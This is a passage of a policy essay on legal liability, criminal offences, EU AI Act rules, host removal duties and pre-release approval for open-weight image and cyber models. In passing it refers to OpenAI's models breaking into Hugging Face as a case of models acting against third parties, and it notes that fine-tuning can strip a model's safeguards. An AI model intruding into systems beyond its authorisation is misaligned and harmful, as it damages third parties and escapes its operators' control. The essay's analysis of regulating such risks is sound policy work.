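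The hardest cases may be models like those on Civitai that reproduce one woman's face. Such a model can make ordinary portraits, but a user can combine it with another model that produces nudity. A court would have to consider the face model's name, its description and where its maker shared it. The developer of a general image model has a better defence, though it might have to prove that it took all reasonable steps. With open weights, those steps, such as removing nude pictures from the training data, come before release.

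The three friends' model writes malicious software, so neither offence covers them. If they lived in Britain, an older offence might. Since 2008 the Computer Misuse Act has made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to supply a program or data while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. The way the friends retrained their model is good evidence of how they expected people to use it.

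If a company commits one of the 2026 offences, any director who consented or knowingly let it happen is also guilty. Itai Tech, the nudify company that applied to be removed from the British company register, could not have protected its managers from prosecution by doing so. The offences also cover acts abroad by UK nationals and UK companies.

There do not seem to have been any prosecutions yet. The Home Office published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only in October. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that police investigating people who made fake images with Grok have had trouble with anonymous accounts, foreign borders and access to platforms' data. Users of an open-weight model would be even harder to trace, although whoever uploaded the model may be traceable through an account with the host.

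American federal law focuses mainly on the images. In September, according to Tech Times' *Washington Man Allegedly Used AI to Turn Hundreds of Children's Public Photos* (2026), prosecutors accused a 23-year-old of using an app to alter hundreds of photographs, some of children, and of possessing the results. They did not charge the app's supplier. To convict a supplier as an accomplice, prosecutors would have to prove that it meant to help. Some states have gone further, including Tennessee, which in 2025 made it a felony to produce, distribute or possess software designed specifically to create AI-generated abuse images of children.

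### The European ban

The European Union's ban on AI systems that produce child abuse images, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers more general-purpose tools than the British offences. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the ban if such output is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

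The official examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting its use and detecting abuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can use all of these, but most of them stop working after an open release. Clean training data is the most likely to last. William Fry thinks that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate, so a licence that forbids fake nudes would not be enough.

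Much then depends on whether fine-tuning is a significant modification. If it is, the developer of a clean base model has complied even though a hobbyist can undo its work. Fine-tuning an image model can take only minutes, which is an argument for calling the modification minor, but the change to the model's abilities may still be large.

The ban also has two gaps for open weights. First, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes its wording, which refers to an "AI system". Under the AI Act, a model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface, so the ban may not cover a bare file of weights even though it covers an app built on them. Second, the Act defines placing a system on the market as a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a model for free is probably not covered, though William Fry notes that national criminal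 law still governs most private conduct.

Fines can be as hard to collect as damages. The maximum fine for breaking the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A company with €1 million in sales could therefore owe at most €70,000. But the authorities do not have to wait for an injury. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals can complain to regulators or go to court to enforce the ban, and that draft guidelines on how it applies are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

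### Removal duties for hosts

Regulators can usually find a host even when they can't find an uploader. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms that carry users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The duty took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties from platforms that ignore it. It covers images, including AI fakes, but not the models that can produce them, so a woman whose face someone has trained into a model on Civitai cannot use the Act to have the model deleted. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes a 48-hour duty that also concerns intimate images.

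The British tool offences affect hosts of models, but a host commits no offence by storing a user's upload if it did not know that the file was an illegal generator and removes it promptly once it knows. After a detailed complaint, a host may therefore have to delete the model to avoid breaking the law. This rule avoids much of the harm that strict liability for hosts would cause to poor but honest developers, because the host doesn't have to judge every uploader in advance.

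Its weakness is that someone has to notice the model. A European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and that only 3% had any moderation, according to Stan (2026), *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. Some of these may be general image editors, which the British offences treat leniently but the European ban may not. On the day the ban began, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudify apps off their services, but people mostly download weights elsewhere.

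Removing a model also leaves existing copies in circulation. For example, 4chan users kept sharing models after they were deleted. But removal makes a model harder for casual users to find, and a schoolboy who wants to make fake nude images of a classmate is less likely than a professional criminal to search for a mirror.

### Approval before release

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best liability rule for AI but still concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". Society depends on developers to discover the dangers of their models, but the fear of creating evidence for plaintiffs discourages them from looking. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks properly. This weakens Shavell's main argument for liability, that private parties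 know more than officials, because even if developers know more now, liability gives them a reason not to learn more.

A regulator that could block a release could also get the firm with $5 billion in assets and a possible $200 billion disaster to adopt the $200 million comprehensive safety regime, which neither liability rule did. The firm could afford the regime and would adopt it if publishing were still worth the money. A regulator could also count benefits that the supplier does not receive, and so approve the university laboratory's translation model, which strict liability would keep off the market. In practice, officials may be too cautious, since the public blames them for approving a model that causes a disaster but seldom notices the models they refuse.

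In Britain, a developer that tests whether its model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if it does. The 2026 Act lets the government authorise selected organisations to run such tests under strict conditions. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the government's AI Security Institute, welcomes this but warns that checking base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run themselves. To be useful, a test of an open-weight model must include an attempt to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

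*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three US federal proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, relies mostly on transparency. According to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it would require large developers to publish and follow a plan covering catastrophic risks, incidents, the security of their weights and decisions about deployment. Weight security protects closed models from theft but matters little for a developer that releases its weights openly. The decision to release them matters much more, and a plan that omitted it would be hard to defend. But Transformer notes that Trahan's revised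 version sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company could apparently release a model under a weak plan until the regulator blocked it.

The FRONTIER Act's coverage depends on thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which the regulator could raise. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, one sponsor says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Google and Amazon would easily meet the thresholds, but a company that earns little because it gives its models away might not.

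Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This proposal suits open weights best because nobody can recall published weights, so the government has to act before publication.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see risks that a developer would rather not document, which addresses part of Ramakrishnan's concern. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That fits OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face much better than the clinic attack, in which the model did what the stranger wanted. Victims could also collect only as much as the developer could pay. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

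All three proposals concentrate on the companies that build advanced models. The friends, who only altered one, would probably need no one's approval.

### The case against restricting open weights

The best-known official argument against restriction is in a 2024 NTIA report, which assessed how much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. Policy since then has mostly favoured openness. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, with an exemption for published weights, but it abandoned the controls in May. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and left release decisions to developers.

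NTIA based its conclusion on the models of 2024. Open models are now only months behind the leading closed ones on cyber capabilities, so an ability that worries officials in a closed model could soon be in one that anyone can download. This is a reason to collect the evidence NTIA asked for. It doesn't show that an American restriction would work, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If the United States alone stopped its companies from publishing weights, it would remove the weaker models and leave Kimi K3.1 Pro available.

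The objection is much weaker against the tool offences. Few people lose anything of value when a model built to make fake nude images of women disappears, so a country gains from banning it even if other countries allow it.

American courts might also refuse to let officials decide in advance what people may publish. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to obtain a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Weights may receive less protection than source code, because people can't read them as an explanation. A rule limited to commercial sales would be even more likely to survive a challenge, but it would not cover free releases.

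### Anonymous and foreign suppliers

Criminal law has a clear advantage over damages against an anonymous domestic uploader. A victim who sues has to pay lawyers to find out who owns a username, and may then find that the owner has no money. Police can get a warrant for the host's records at public expense, and a court can punish the owner even if they have no money. The advantage shrinks if the uploader used false details or lives in a country that will not cooperate. Extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and few countries have yet made it a crime to supply these tools.

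Criminal law can do little about a laboratory in Beijing, because China does not extradite its own citizens and the tool offences would not cover a general-purpose model such as Moonshot's. A government can instead regulate the businesses that bring the model to users. It could forbid hosts in its jurisdiction to distribute an unapproved model, cloud companies to run it, and application builders to sell products based on it. Enforcing these rules would not require a Chinese court's help. They would affect the largest models most, since few people own hardware that can run them. They would have less effect on smaller models, including most of those that make fake nudes, because these fit on an ordinary computer and a user who already has the file no longer needs a host.

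These penalties and rules do more to protect future victims than to help past ones. Imprisoning the three friends would not pay the patient's $4 million, and they would earn almost nothing in prison for the patient to collect.
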